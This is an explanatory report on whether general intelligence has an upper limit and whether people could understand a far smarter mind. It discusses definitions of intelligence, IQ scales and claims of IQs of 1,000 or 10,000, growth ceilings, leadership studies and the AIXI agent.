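# Whether General Intelligence Has a Ceiling, and Whether a Far Higher Intelligence Could Be Understood by People

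## What a ceiling on intelligence would be, and what it means to understand a smarter mind

General intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task. Humans have more of it than chimpanzees do, and several companies are trying to build machines with more of it than any human. Their work has made two questions more pressing. Does general intelligence have a ceiling, meaning a level it cannot exceed? And if a mind were far above the human level, could people still understand it?

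François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC reasoning puzzles, claims that intelligence has a ceiling. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he rejects talk of future machines with "10,000 IQ" and compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder". Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, more polishing gains little. Towell takes Chollet to mean that human intelligence is already fairly close to the ceiling.

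The same essay illustrates the question about understanding with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. A laboratory can check the prediction by crystallising the protein. But Towell argues that nobody can follow how the program reaches its answer, a process that involves thousands of parts interacting simultaneously.

### Achievement and efficiency

Whether Chollet's ball is a good picture depends on what one means by intelligence, and two definitions pull in different directions here.

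The achievement definition equates intelligence with how much an agent can get done across many tasks. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a definition meant to fit humans, dogs, flies and robots, whatever their senses, goals or hardware. Its formal score, the Legg–Hutter measure, is an agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily.

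The efficiency definition, which Chollet set out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), treats intelligence as how efficiently an agent turns experience into skill. Chollet objects to measuring skill alone because a designer can produce it with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. A program can become very good at a video game this way and remain helpless outside it. If two people reach the same strength at chess, one after fifty games and the other after five thousand, the first is the more efficient learner. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes this definition as a shift from outcomes to processes and compares it with how people talk in schools, where they tend to use "gifted" for the fast learner rather than the "walking encyclopedia".

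According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), achievement definitions risk being so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while efficiency definitions risk measuring only aptitude for a particular family of puzzles once researchers turn them into those puzzles.

Efficiency is the ratio of skill gained to experience used. No learner can draw more from an example than it contains, so the ratio has a best possible value. An agent at that value could still achieve more with more data, memory or time, so one can accept Chollet's bound and deny that it caps achievement.

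Towell accepts the bound but doubts that humans are near it in general. He appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no single method is best across all possible problems, and argues that evolution fitted human thought to the problems our ancestors met. The theorem is weaker support for his view than he suggests, because "all possible problems" includes endless problems with no pattern, and the real world may contain few of those. Some of the evidence on Chollet's side is also out of date. Towell gives ARC scores of about 85% for humans and much less for machines, but several models, beginning with OpenAI's o3 at 87.5%, have since passed 85% on the first version of the test. The raw scores therefore no longer favour humans, but this doesn't refute Chollet, because such models train on far more text than a person could ever read, and his definition takes into account how much experience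 a system has used.

### Speed, memory and quality of thought

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms a superior intellect might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing one. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better.

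Two minds differ in speed if both could reach the same results but one would get there sooner, and in quality if extra time alone would not close the gap. Bostrom noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, so a very large speed gap between people and machines is easy to imagine. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) adapts an idea from the novelist Vernor Vinge to show how little extra speed might achieve, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

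It is harder to say whether a group's advantage over an individual is one of speed or quality. A thousand mathematicians working together have only a speed advantage over one immortal mathematician if she could eventually do everything they do, but they have a quality advantage if they succeed because of ideas she would never have. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence as reliably outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. A machine could meet that definition through speed, a large number of copies or better thinking.

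A gap in knowledge alone seems easy to close with a library and enough time. People disagree about memory. Chollet holds that humans can get most of a machine's memory advantage from external tools such as notebooks and databases. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables but doesn't let anyone consider them together. He argues that a person can still relate only about seven at a time, and so can't see a pattern that exists only in the whole set. If he is right, a large enough difference in working memory amounts to a quality gap. He cites AlphaFold as evidence, but it doesn't quite establish this. It shows that a program found what people had failed to find for decades, but a very patient person might still have been able to get there by small steps.

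The same uncertainty applies to present AI systems. Genewein and colleagues describe a hypothesis called the abstraction barrier, which holds that systems that learn mainly from human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models use, all of it written before Newton, and think it highly unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity by reasoning. If the hypothesis holds, the superhuman performance of these systems comes entirely from speed and memory. Nobody has run the experiment, and Genewein and colleagues treat the question as open.

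### Where growth could stop

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that help build better AI systems, lists six places where the resulting growth might level off.

The highest ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself, which is set by logic and by the tasks. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game whose starting position favoured its opponent, and it might find some chaotic systems impossible to predict. A lower ceiling is the most intelligence that a given amount of resources can produce. Even with perfect hardware and algorithms, a mind in our solar system would have only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars to draw on, and expanding to the others would be slow.

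The design of the system can impose a lower ceiling. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, as may the best possible neural network compared with the best program for the same amount of computing. Training data can also limit a system. The records that people have, or could gather in time, leave out a great deal, especially skills that nobody can put into words, so even a very intelligent system might lack those skills. The rise in intelligence could also stall before reaching any of these limits because of some shortcoming in the AI that began it.

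Only the limit of intelligence itself applies to every possible mind. Ord points out that people who discuss runaway growth sometimes assume, without saying so, that it would continue to that limit, when it could stop well below it.

A ceiling is also hard to predict. Walsh describes a system that improves forever, but by half as much each time. If it starts at 1 and gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, it approaches 2 and never passes it. Yet shrinking gains do not guarantee a ceiling. In Ord's example, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually exceeds any finite number. Fast early growth does not rule out a ceiling either. In the standard equation for growth that levels off, the rate of change of a quantity A is kA − kA²/K, where k sets the pace and K is the ceiling. While A is tiny compared with K, the subtracted term hardly matters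 and the curve looks like an exponential with no ceiling, so measurements from that period contain almost no information about K.

### A ceiling somewhere and a ceiling nearby

One can fairly easily argue that intelligence has some ceiling. No program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever finish running, and no signal travels faster than light. These limits apply to any mind that runs on an ordinary computer, but they don't show how far below them human intelligence is.

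Anyone who claims that the ceiling lies near the human level needs evidence of how close humans are to it. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is at or close to the limit, or that the limit is far beyond it. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for collectives of machines, because machines can gain speed and memory, copy themselves exactly and share what they learn. This is a good argument that machines could achieve more than humans, but a weaker one that they could think better, since the abstraction barrier, if real, could hold each system near the human level even as its copies multiplied.

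In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares grant that intelligence is complicated and has real bottlenecks. They argue that this was equally true of animal intelligence, yet humans still far surpassed chimpanzees. The comparison shows that chimpanzee intelligence was not a ceiling. But it is a single precedent, and Chollet could answer that intelligence was much further from its limit then.

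### What a number would need

Some claims about a ceiling on intelligence include a number, and what the number means depends on the kind of scale used. Race placings form an ordered scale, which shows the order in which runners finished but not the gaps between them. Temperature in degrees Celsius has equal units, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. The claim that intelligence tops out 50 points above the cleverest human requires equal units. With only an ordered scale, one can say only that some possible mind would rank first.

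Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, it would remain unclear how to assign numbers to them, a problem Ord thinks gets too little attention. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 points on the Elo scale corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points a decade can correctly be described as improving in a straight line, by its rating, or tenfold per decade, by its odds against a fixed opponent.

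Whether a scale has a finite maximum can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose a machine improves from one mistake in 100 tasks to one in 1,000, then one in 10,000. Its accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99% and can never exceed 100%. The same progress raises its average run between mistakes from 100 tasks to 1,000 to 10,000, and that measure has no upper limit. A change of scale that preserves order still ranks the best possible mind first, but it can change that mind's score to almost any number.

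If an exam has 100 questions, nobody can score more than 100, and two people with full marks may differ enormously in ability. A test ceiling is the highest score a test can record, and it is not evidence about the highest possible ability. IQ scores pose a different problem because, as Legg and Hutter note, they express performance relative to a group.

### Following, checking and relying

Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that removing her gallbladder will end her attacks of pain. The patient follows this claim, in the sense used here, if she understands why it is true: stones are blocking the flow of bile, the blockage causes the pain, and the body can manage without the organ. She checks it if she confirms that it is true without understanding why, for instance by noticing a year after the operation that the attacks have stopped. She relies on it if she acts on trust, as most people do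 when they sign the consent form.

When a check happens can matter as much as whether it happens. The patient's recovery confirms the advice only after the organ has been removed, whereas a laboratory can test AlphaFold's prediction before anyone designs a drug around it. People can also use a tool to do the checking. Towell objects that someone must then check the tool, and that unless the chain ends in something a person understands, people are still relying on trust. He may be too strict, because a long record of success is also a kind of check, although it covers only cases that resemble past ones.

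A result is intelligible if a person could follow it, given a willing explainer and enough time. Time matters because a patient may be baffled by a doctor's reasoning in a ten-minute consultation but would understand it after a year of anatomy lessons. The patient's own effort matters too. Willison (2025) quotes Chollet on his blog as saying that understanding "is always self-built", meaning that the listener has to construct and correct her own mental model, and no explainer can do it for her.

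If a smarter mind differed from ours only in speed, patience on both sides should in principle be enough for us to understand it. If it differed in the quality of its thinking, patience might not be enough, but some of its results could still be easy to follow, just as many people can follow a proof they could never have discovered. Following a result takes less than understanding the mind that produced it. A patient may see exactly why her gallbladder has to be removed and have no idea what the surgeon would do if something went wrong during the operation.

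### The cases

This report applies these distinctions to nine specific cases. The first is the IQ scores of 200, 1,000 and 10,000 that people have assigned to superior minds. The next two, AIXI (the most intelligent agent that can be defined) and the most powerful computer that physics allows, have upper limits with a stated basis. The fourth is chess, which has a real ceiling because perfect play exists. The fifth is forecasting and persuasion, skills at which some people think humans are near the limit. The other four are mainly about understanding: a person who runs a superior mind's program with pencil and paper, mathematical proofs written by machines, language models whose written reasoning becomes harder or easier to read, and imagined minds that people could no longer follow.

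## IQ scores of 200, 1,000 and 10,000

An IQ score records a person's rank relative to other people, not an amount of intelligence in the way that a weight in kilograms is an amount of matter. The makers of a test give it to a norm group, a sample of people who represent the whole population, and put their results in order. Anyone who takes the test afterwards gets a score based on where their result would fall in that order.

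To turn the rank into a score, test makers assume that ability follows the bell-shaped normal curve. Suppose a woman does better than 97.7% of the norm group. On a normal curve, 97.7% of people fall below the point two standard deviations above the average, a standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely values spread. Most modern tests fix the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, which gives

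IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average. Her z is 2, so her IQ is 130. The step from 100 to 115 covers as many points as the step from 145 to 160 because the formula makes it so. Nobody has found that the two steps contain the same amount of ability.

Publishers also periodically test a new norm group and reset the average to 100. The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, notes that raw scores have risen over the past century by the equivalent of 30 points in some cases. In those cases, someone who scores 100 today would have scored 130 against the old norms. Because of these resets, the scale could never show a whole population approaching a ceiling.

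One number is still a fair summary of a person's mental abilities, because these tend to go together. Someone good at mathematical puzzles is more likely than average to have a large vocabulary, and psychologists have found the same pattern across nearly all the abilities they test. They call what these abilities have in common the general factor, or g, and a good IQ test estimates it.

### Where the scale runs out

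The normal curve gives every score a rarity:

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 160 | 4 | about 1 in 30,000 |
| 195 | 6.3 | about 1 in 8 billion |
| 200 | 6.7 | about 1 in 76 billion |
| 1,000 | 60 | about 1 in 10^784 |
| 10,000 | 660 | about 1 in 10^94,593 |

If all 8 billion people on Earth took the same perfect test, the top scorer would have an IQ of about 195. Finding one person with an IQ of 200 would take 76 billion people, which is close to the roughly 100 billion who have ever lived. Finding one with an IQ of 1,000 would take more people than there are atoms in the observable universe, which has about 10^80.

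Suppose a machine takes the perfect test with everyone else and comes first. It scores about 195 whether it is slightly better than the best human or far better, because the size of the population sets the maximum score. That maximum is therefore no evidence of a limit on ability.

Real IQ tests stop well below 200. The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used test, has a maximum score of 160, and its scoring is based on a sample of 2,200 people. About 1 person in 30,000 would score 160 or higher, so a sample that size would usually include nobody at that level, and even 160 is extrapolated from lower scores.

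Many of the older reports of IQs around 200 come from a different formula. Early testers took a child's mental age, meaning the age at which a typical child does equally well, divided it by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A five-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 200. Such children are unusual, but more common than one in 76 billion. The formula makes no sense for adults, because a typical forty-year-old doesn't do twice as well as a typical twenty-year-old.

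Differences in IQ scores continue to predict achievement well above 130. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project, tested children before the age of 13 and followed those in the top 1% into middle age. In an article for Nautilus, Hsu reports that the highest-scoring group, at the 1-in-10,000 level or above (an IQ of about 156), were 18 times as likely as the lowest-scoring group to have earned a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and six times as likely to hold a patent. Much further up, there are too few people to compare.

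An IQ score therefore gives a person's rank and, up to about the mid-150s, some idea of what they are likely to achieve. A score of 1,000 gives neither, and anyone who uses such a number must have got it from something other than a test. Three well-known numbers have very different origins.

### Hsu's 1,000

Hsu's figure comes from a calculation about DNA. People differ at many places in the genome, and at some of them one version slightly raises intelligence and the other slightly lowers it. Hsu estimates the number of such places at about 10,000. He assumes that their effects simply add up, so that a person's total resembles the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses.

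With fair coins, the average is 5,000 heads and the standard deviation is 50. Someone with the favourable version at every place would have 5,000 more than average, or 100 standard deviations. At 15 points each, added to the average IQ of 100, that makes an IQ of 1,600. Hsu speaks more loosely of "IQs of order 1,000", and adds that it isn't clear whether scores mean anything in this range.

The coins are probably not fair, because Hsu's data suggest that the unfavourable version of a variant is usually the rarer one, with a frequency of perhaps 10% to 20%. At 10%, an average person has only 1,000 unfavourable versions to lose, and the standard deviation is about 30. Losing all of them would therefore raise the score by about 33 standard deviations, to an IQ of 600. At 20%, the same calculation gives 850. It also assumes that every variant is equally strong. If some are much stronger than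 others, the figure falls further, because a few strong variants then account for much of the spread and the rest add less.

Hsu makes clear that the estimate of 10,000 variants is shaky. He compared the DNA of several thousand people in pairs to see how many extra differences went with a gap of one standard deviation in ability. He found about 40, which is smaller than the random fluctuations of 50 to 100. He argues that the true number of variants can't be much larger than 10,000, or the extra differences would have stood out from these fluctuations. He also argues that it can't be very small, or earlier studies would have found variants with large effects.

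Hsu's argument depends mostly on the assumption that genetic effects add up. He has good reasons to think that they do among people alive today. Relatives resemble each other in IQ roughly in proportion to the genes they share, and cattle breeders predict milk yield well with purely additive models. Uncommon variants also rarely occur together (about 1% of the time if each has a frequency of 10%), so any interaction between them contributes little to the differences among people.

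But in his worked example, nearly everyone has between 900 and 1,100 unfavourable versions, and the ideal person has none. A relationship that is linear between 900 and 1,100 may stop being linear long before zero.

The same extrapolation gives impossible results for height. Hsu's method gave roughly the same number of variants for height as for intelligence, and a standard deviation of height is about 7 centimetres. A person 100 standard deviations above average would be nearly nine metres tall, and a person 33 above would be about four metres tall. Weight increases faster than bone strength as people get taller, so the skeleton would fail at some point. The effects of the variants on height must therefore eventually stop adding up, and nobody knows where this would happen for intelligence.

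Hsu replies to such doubts with examples from breeding. After more than 100 generations of selection on maize, the high-oil and low-oil strains differ in oil content by about 32 of the original population's standard deviations, and there is still variation to select. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. These examples are strong evidence that selection can carry a trait far beyond anything in the original population, but they don't show that a trait can rise by 100 standard deviations. The maize figure is the gap between two strains that breeders pushed in opposite directions. Farm hens have nearly reached a physical limit, since a hen needs about a day to form an egg.

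*Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), a hostile reply on Freethought Blogs, objects that Hsu has no idea what an IQ of 1,000 means and that nobody really knows what an IQ of 100 means. The second claim goes too far, because an IQ of 100 means an average result in the norm group. The first is fair, but Hsu concedes it. He is confident only that the ideal person would be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, and that could still hold if his estimate were far too high. A tenth of his figure would be 10 standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of 250.

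Hsu gets his figure of 1,000 by counting favourable gene variants and converting the count into IQ points at the rate that holds for ordinary people, so the figure is not a rank. If the conversion were sound, it would give a ceiling for human brains built from variants that already exist. New mutations could raise that ceiling, and it would not apply to machines.

### Son's 10,000

At a conference in Barcelona in February 2017, SoftBank founder Masayoshi Son predicted that a single computer chip would have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000 within three decades, The Japan Times (2017) reported. SoftBank, a Japanese technology and investment company, had recently spent $32 billion on the chip designer ARM, and Son was looking for partners.

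Son started from a forecast about transistors, the tiny switches on a chip. SoftBank (2015) published slides showing the number on a chip rising from 3 billion in 2010 to 30 billion in 2018, when it would exceed the human brain, and to 3 quadrillion in 2040. In remarks quoted by Fanatical Futurist (2017), Son says that humans haven't improved their brains' hardware for thousands of years, while chips will have a million times more transistors in 30 years. He infers that the chips will be smarter than us.

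The forecast doesn't yield an IQ of 10,000, even if intelligence grows in proportion to the number of switches. Three quadrillion is 100,000 times the 30 billion that the slides give for the brain, whereas an IQ of 10,000 is 100 times the average score. The number has also varied. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reports that the same speech predicted 1,000 times the average human IQ, which would be 100,000. By 2024, Son was speaking of a machine 10,000 times smarter than a human, according to *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial superintelligence* (Daniel, 2024). As a multiple of average IQ, that would be a score of a million.

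Multiplying IQs is a mistake because the scale has no true zero. An IQ of 0 is as far below average as 200 is above it. It would be the score of the lowest-ranked person among about 76 billion, and that person would still have some intelligence. A person with an IQ of 140 is therefore not 40% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100.

Transistors are also a poor stand-in for neurons. A neuron can have thousands of connections, while a transistor is a single switch, and a chip does nothing without a program. Having more transistors than a brain has neurons does not make a chip that runs a spreadsheet any more intelligent. More transistors do increase the amount of computing that a good program could use, but nobody knows how to express that advantage in IQ points.

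Total Telecom (2017) reports that Son told his audience an IQ of 10,000 is "beyond average people's comprehension". That claim doesn't follow from the number of transistors either, since more transistors might only add speed.

### Bostrom's 6,455

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made up an AI with an IQ of 6,455 to show that such figures are useless. He argued that IQ scores are informative only because researchers have found out what they correlate with. For example, people with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel at school and do well in demanding jobs. Even if we could somehow establish that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, he argued, we would have no idea what it could do. It might even have less general intelligence than an ordinary adult, because it could be a bundle of special-purpose programs that solve test puzzles superbly and do little else.

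He suggested, without using a number, that a superintelligence may be smart compared with us in the way that an average person is smart compared with a beetle or a worm. This still doesn't tell anyone what to expect. For practical purposes he preferred to list tasks, such as hacking, social manipulation and technology research, and ask whether a system could do each one well enough to gain power from it. The answers would at least help someone decide whether to switch the system on.

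### A stopping level with no number

Some people think that intelligence stops rising at a definite level, which they identify with an argument about computers rather than a score. DragonGod, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, holds that the human mind is already universal. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. If human thought has a similar property, DragonGod argues, there is no higher level to reach, and a superior mind could differ from ours only in speed or memory.

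Another commenter asked whether this is true of a person with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90. If universality begins at some score, it is odd that scoring ten points lower would leave a person permanently unable to understand some ideas, while scoring ten points higher would only save time. If it has no sharp threshold, some people are closer to it than others, and a future mind might be closer still.

A defender of the threshold idea could answer that every healthy adult is above the threshold, and that IQ differences among them reflect only speed and memory. In that case, a person with an IQ of 70 could learn quantum mechanics, given unlimited time, notebooks and patience. Nobody has tested this, and IQ scores couldn't settle it, because a timed test measures the speed and quality of thought together.

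### Machines that take IQ tests

AI systems now do well on the same tests that people take. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models scored above the human average. In April 2025, the website Tracking AI reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on a puzzle test that Mensa Norway publishes online, but only 116 on a similar test that had never been on the internet. The 20-point gap suggests that o3 may have scored higher on the Mensa test partly because it was familiar with the questions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither score shows how well the best current systems would do.

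The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that even a genuine high score wouldn't show that a machine has much general intelligence. Skill at solving puzzles may go with broader abilities in humans, but it needn't in machines. Similarly, a doctor can learn something about a patient's general strength from her grip, but a bench vice grips harder than any patient and can't do other things that take strength, such as climbing stairs.

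They describe AI as a "strange intelligence", meaning that its strengths and weaknesses don't come in the combinations familiar from people. It may be superhuman at one task and worse than a child at the next, and it may mix deep insight with absurd mistakes on the same subject. They also deny that anyone can reduce general intelligence to one number without arbitrary choices. One scoring method might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, just as reasonable, would weight the tasks differently and give a very different result.

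The argument also applies to a criticism of machines. Researchers can alter a picture in ways people don't notice and cause an image-recognition program to misidentify what it shows. Some critics say this proves that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that if one system is better at language and another is better at handling objects, their ranking depends on how much weight each skill gets. But a machine that was better than people at every task would rank above them under any weighting, so comparing them wouldn't require a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is unlikely as long as its architecture differs from ours, but that prediction doesn't follow from the claim that intelligence has many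 dimensions. If they are right that general intelligence has no single scale, it also has no single ceiling, though each ability could have its own.

### Talking across a gap of 30 points

IQ also comes up in debates about whether people could understand a much smarter mind. A popular claim is that two people can't really communicate if their scores differ by more than 30 points. It seems to go back to the American psychologist Leta Hollingworth, who spent over twenty years looking for children with extremely high scores. Her book *Children Above 180 IQ*, published in 1942 after her death, describes twelve of them from in and around New York City. Hollingworth used the older mental-age formula, so her scores aren't comparable to modern ones. On a modern scale, an IQ of 180 is a 1-in-20-million result, and one city would be unlikely to produce twelve.

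Hollingworth observed that children tend to follow a leader who is more intelligent than they are, but not too much more. In her view, this kind of leadership usually fails to form, or breaks up, once the gap exceeds about 30 IQ points. The popular claim extends her observation about leadership among children to whether any two people can understand each other, but it isn't based on an experiment in which people with known IQ gaps tried to explain things to one another.

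The rule is also hard to reconcile with ordinary life. Two adults chosen at random have about a one in six chance of scoring more than 30 points apart. Siblings raised together have more similar scores, with a correlation of 0.47 in the figures Hsu gives, but about one pair in twenty would still differ by more than 30 points, and those siblings can talk to each other. The children Hollingworth studied often had trouble finding companions, but a lack of shared interests is enough to explain much of that.

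### Leaders who are too clever for their group

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton turned the idea about leadership into mathematical models in a 1985 paper, *Intelligence and Personal Influence in Groups*. A more intelligent leader has better ideas than a larger share of the group, which increases her influence. But she also tends to propose more sophisticated plans. According to Big Think's *Why highly intelligent people make the worst leaders*, Simonton reasoned that members may miss the intricacies of such plans and carry them out badly. Influence should therefore rise with intelligence up to a point and then fall.

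According to the theory, the ideal leader's IQ is about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. That would be about 118 for a group with an average IQ of 100 and about 133 for a group with an average of 115, so whether someone is too clever to lead depends on the group.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested this prediction. According to EHS Today's *Are You Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, the sample was 379 mid-level managers in seven multinational companies. The managers took the Wonderlic, a short timed intelligence test, and people who worked with them rated their leadership. The ratings covered two styles that usually go with effective leadership. Transformational leaders inspire people with a vision, and instrumental leaders set a strategy and help people carry it out.

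The managers had an average IQ of 111. Their colleagues' ratings of them for good leadership rose with intelligence up to about 120 and then began to fall. The British Psychological Society reports that above 128 the link between higher intelligence and lower ratings was statistically significant. The researchers had also expected the cleverest managers to show more of the harmful styles, such as leaving people without any leadership, but they found no sign of this.

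The study measured colleagues' perceptions rather than objective performance, as the University of Lausanne, where Antonakis works, points out. A manager whose staff find her hard to follow may still make excellent decisions. Antonakis expects very intelligent leaders to have less trouble in strategic roles, where others judge them mainly by whether they meet their targets. Colleagues can check whether a leader has met targets without following the leader's reasoning.

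The study also doesn't reach very far up the scale. Even if the managers' scores had spread as widely as the general population's, only about nine of the 379 would have scored above 141. Under Simonton's theory, the turning point at 120 shifts with the average intelligence of the group being led, so it is not a ceiling on intelligence, or even on leadership.

The data don't show whether people could understand a machine far more intelligent than any human, even if some staff already can't follow a manager with an IQ of 130. If the curve kept falling, it would eventually predict ratings below the lowest mark on the questionnaire, so it must stop applying at some unknown point.

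The study also provides little evidence about what people could understand under better conditions, since people in a busy office often lack the time or willingness to explain things. The managers may have been little or no better than their colleagues at explaining themselves. A mind far above the human level might explain its ideas more clearly than any manager could, or it might rely on concepts that no explanation could convey. Data from managers and their staff can't show which is more likely, because they were all human.

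## AIXI, the most intelligent agent that can be defined

The Legg–Hutter measure, which unlike IQ doesn't rank anyone against a population, has a maximum score. That score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that he formed the name from "AI" and the Greek letter ξ (xi).

### The formula

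Legg and Hutter began with definitions of intelligence that psychologists had proposed over the previous century. Most of them describe an individual who pursues goals in a world that is partly unknown. Legg and Hutter condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn this into mathematics, they borrowed a method from research on animals. Nobody can explain to a rat what it is supposed to do, so researchers reward it with food when it does the right thing. The formula uses numbers as rewards:

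Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, or more exactly its policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible history of what the agent has done and observed.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It could be a maze, a card game or a stock market.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
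- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.
- Σ is the sum over all computable environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The weights add up to no more than 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

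### How AIXI predicts and chooses

AIXI is not told which environment it is in, so it treats every computable environment as a hypothesis. It uses the weights as starting probabilities, which makes simpler hypotheses more likely at first.

Before each action, AIXI considers every sequence of actions it could take and every response it might get. It works out the total reward each plan would bring under each hypothesis, averages these totals weighted by the probability of each hypothesis, and takes the first action of the best plan. It then sees what happens and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Hypotheses that predicted the outcome gain probability, and those that ruled it out drop to zero. Then AIXI plans again.

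AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. It tries an unfamiliar action when what it might learn is likely to increase its later rewards, and it stops exploring when the information would no longer make up for the reward lost in getting it. Someone must still decide how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. According to Genewein and colleagues, no single choice is correct for tasks that never end.

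### A toy example with three worlds

An agent faces a machine with a red button and a blue button. It presses one, sees whether it gets a reward, and then presses either button once more. Each reward is worth half a point, so the most the agent can earn is 1 point. It starts without knowing which of three possible worlds it is in.

| World | Button that pays | Weight | Red-first agent earns | Blue-first agent earns |
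|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red both times | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | blue both times | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| C | blue, then red | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |

The red-first agent starts with red and the blue-first agent with blue. Both press the same button again if it paid and switch if it didn't. Their scores are:

Red-first: (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 1/2) + (1/8 × 0) = 0.625

Blue-first: (1/2 × 1/2) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/8 × 1/2) = 0.5625

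The red-first agent does what AIXI would do if these were the only worlds. World A has more weight than the other two together, which favours starting with red. If red gives no reward, the agent can't be in world A, and world B is twice as likely as world C, so it should try blue. No other strategy scores more than 0.625. An agent that knew its world in advance would score 0.875, but a real agent has to use presses to find out which world it is in.

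The full measure works the same way with infinitely many worlds. AIXI is defined as an agent whose weighted average is as large as possible, so no agent can score higher. The only thing left to prove is that such an agent exists. One does if the rewards are bounded, the total weight given to future rewards is finite, and the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step.

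AIXI has the best average, but other agents can beat it in particular worlds, as the blue-first agent does in world B. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that some agents would do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with knowledge of our environment, and that nobody would want to ride in a car AIXI was driving. Genewein and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data as its rival.

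### When the weights change

If we swap the weights of worlds A and B, so that B has 1/2 and A has 1/4, the red-first agent's score falls to 0.5 and the blue-first agent's rises to 0.6875, the new maximum. The blue-first agent is now the more intelligent of the two, although neither agent has changed.

The weights in the real measure can change too, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program for a chess game can be a few characters long in a language with a built-in command for chess, but might take several pages in another. Theorists call the chosen language the reference machine.

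The choice of language matters little for an agent that only makes predictions. A program written in one universal language can run in any other through a fixed-length interpreter, so switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to K. For a predictable sequence of symbols, an ideal predictor makes at most a fixed multiple of K mistakes. A poor choice of language therefore adds only a limited number of mistakes.

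Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that also acts has no such protection. They describe a reference machine that gives a very high weight to a world with a trap. For example, this world might be the same as the ordinary one, except that an agent that ever leaves its room never gets any reward again.

If AIXI starts out 99% sure of the trap, it will stay in the room as long as its expected reward for staying is above 0.01. Leaving would earn it at most 1, and only if there is no trap, so the expected reward for leaving is at most 0.01. Both worlds look the same from inside the room, so AIXI sees no evidence against the trap and remains 99% sure of it forever. A predictor with the same false belief would correct it, because it would see what happened to people who left.

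Leike and Hutter proved that, for any policy a computer can follow, some reference machine makes AIXI imitate that policy as closely as one likes. If the policy is bad, this version of AIXI scores close to the minimum on an ordinary reference machine. Any computable agent, however bad, also scores close to the maximum on some reference machine.

An earlier argument for AIXI was that no agent could beat it in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every policy, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents.

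These machines are arguably contrived, since nobody would build such a trap into a normal programming language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) discusses a rule that would exclude them by accepting only machines that a short program can translate to or from an agreed standard. But someone would have to choose the standard, and even ordinary languages can give the same world very different weights. If a world takes 100 more bits to describe in one language than in another, its weight differs by a factor of about 10^30.

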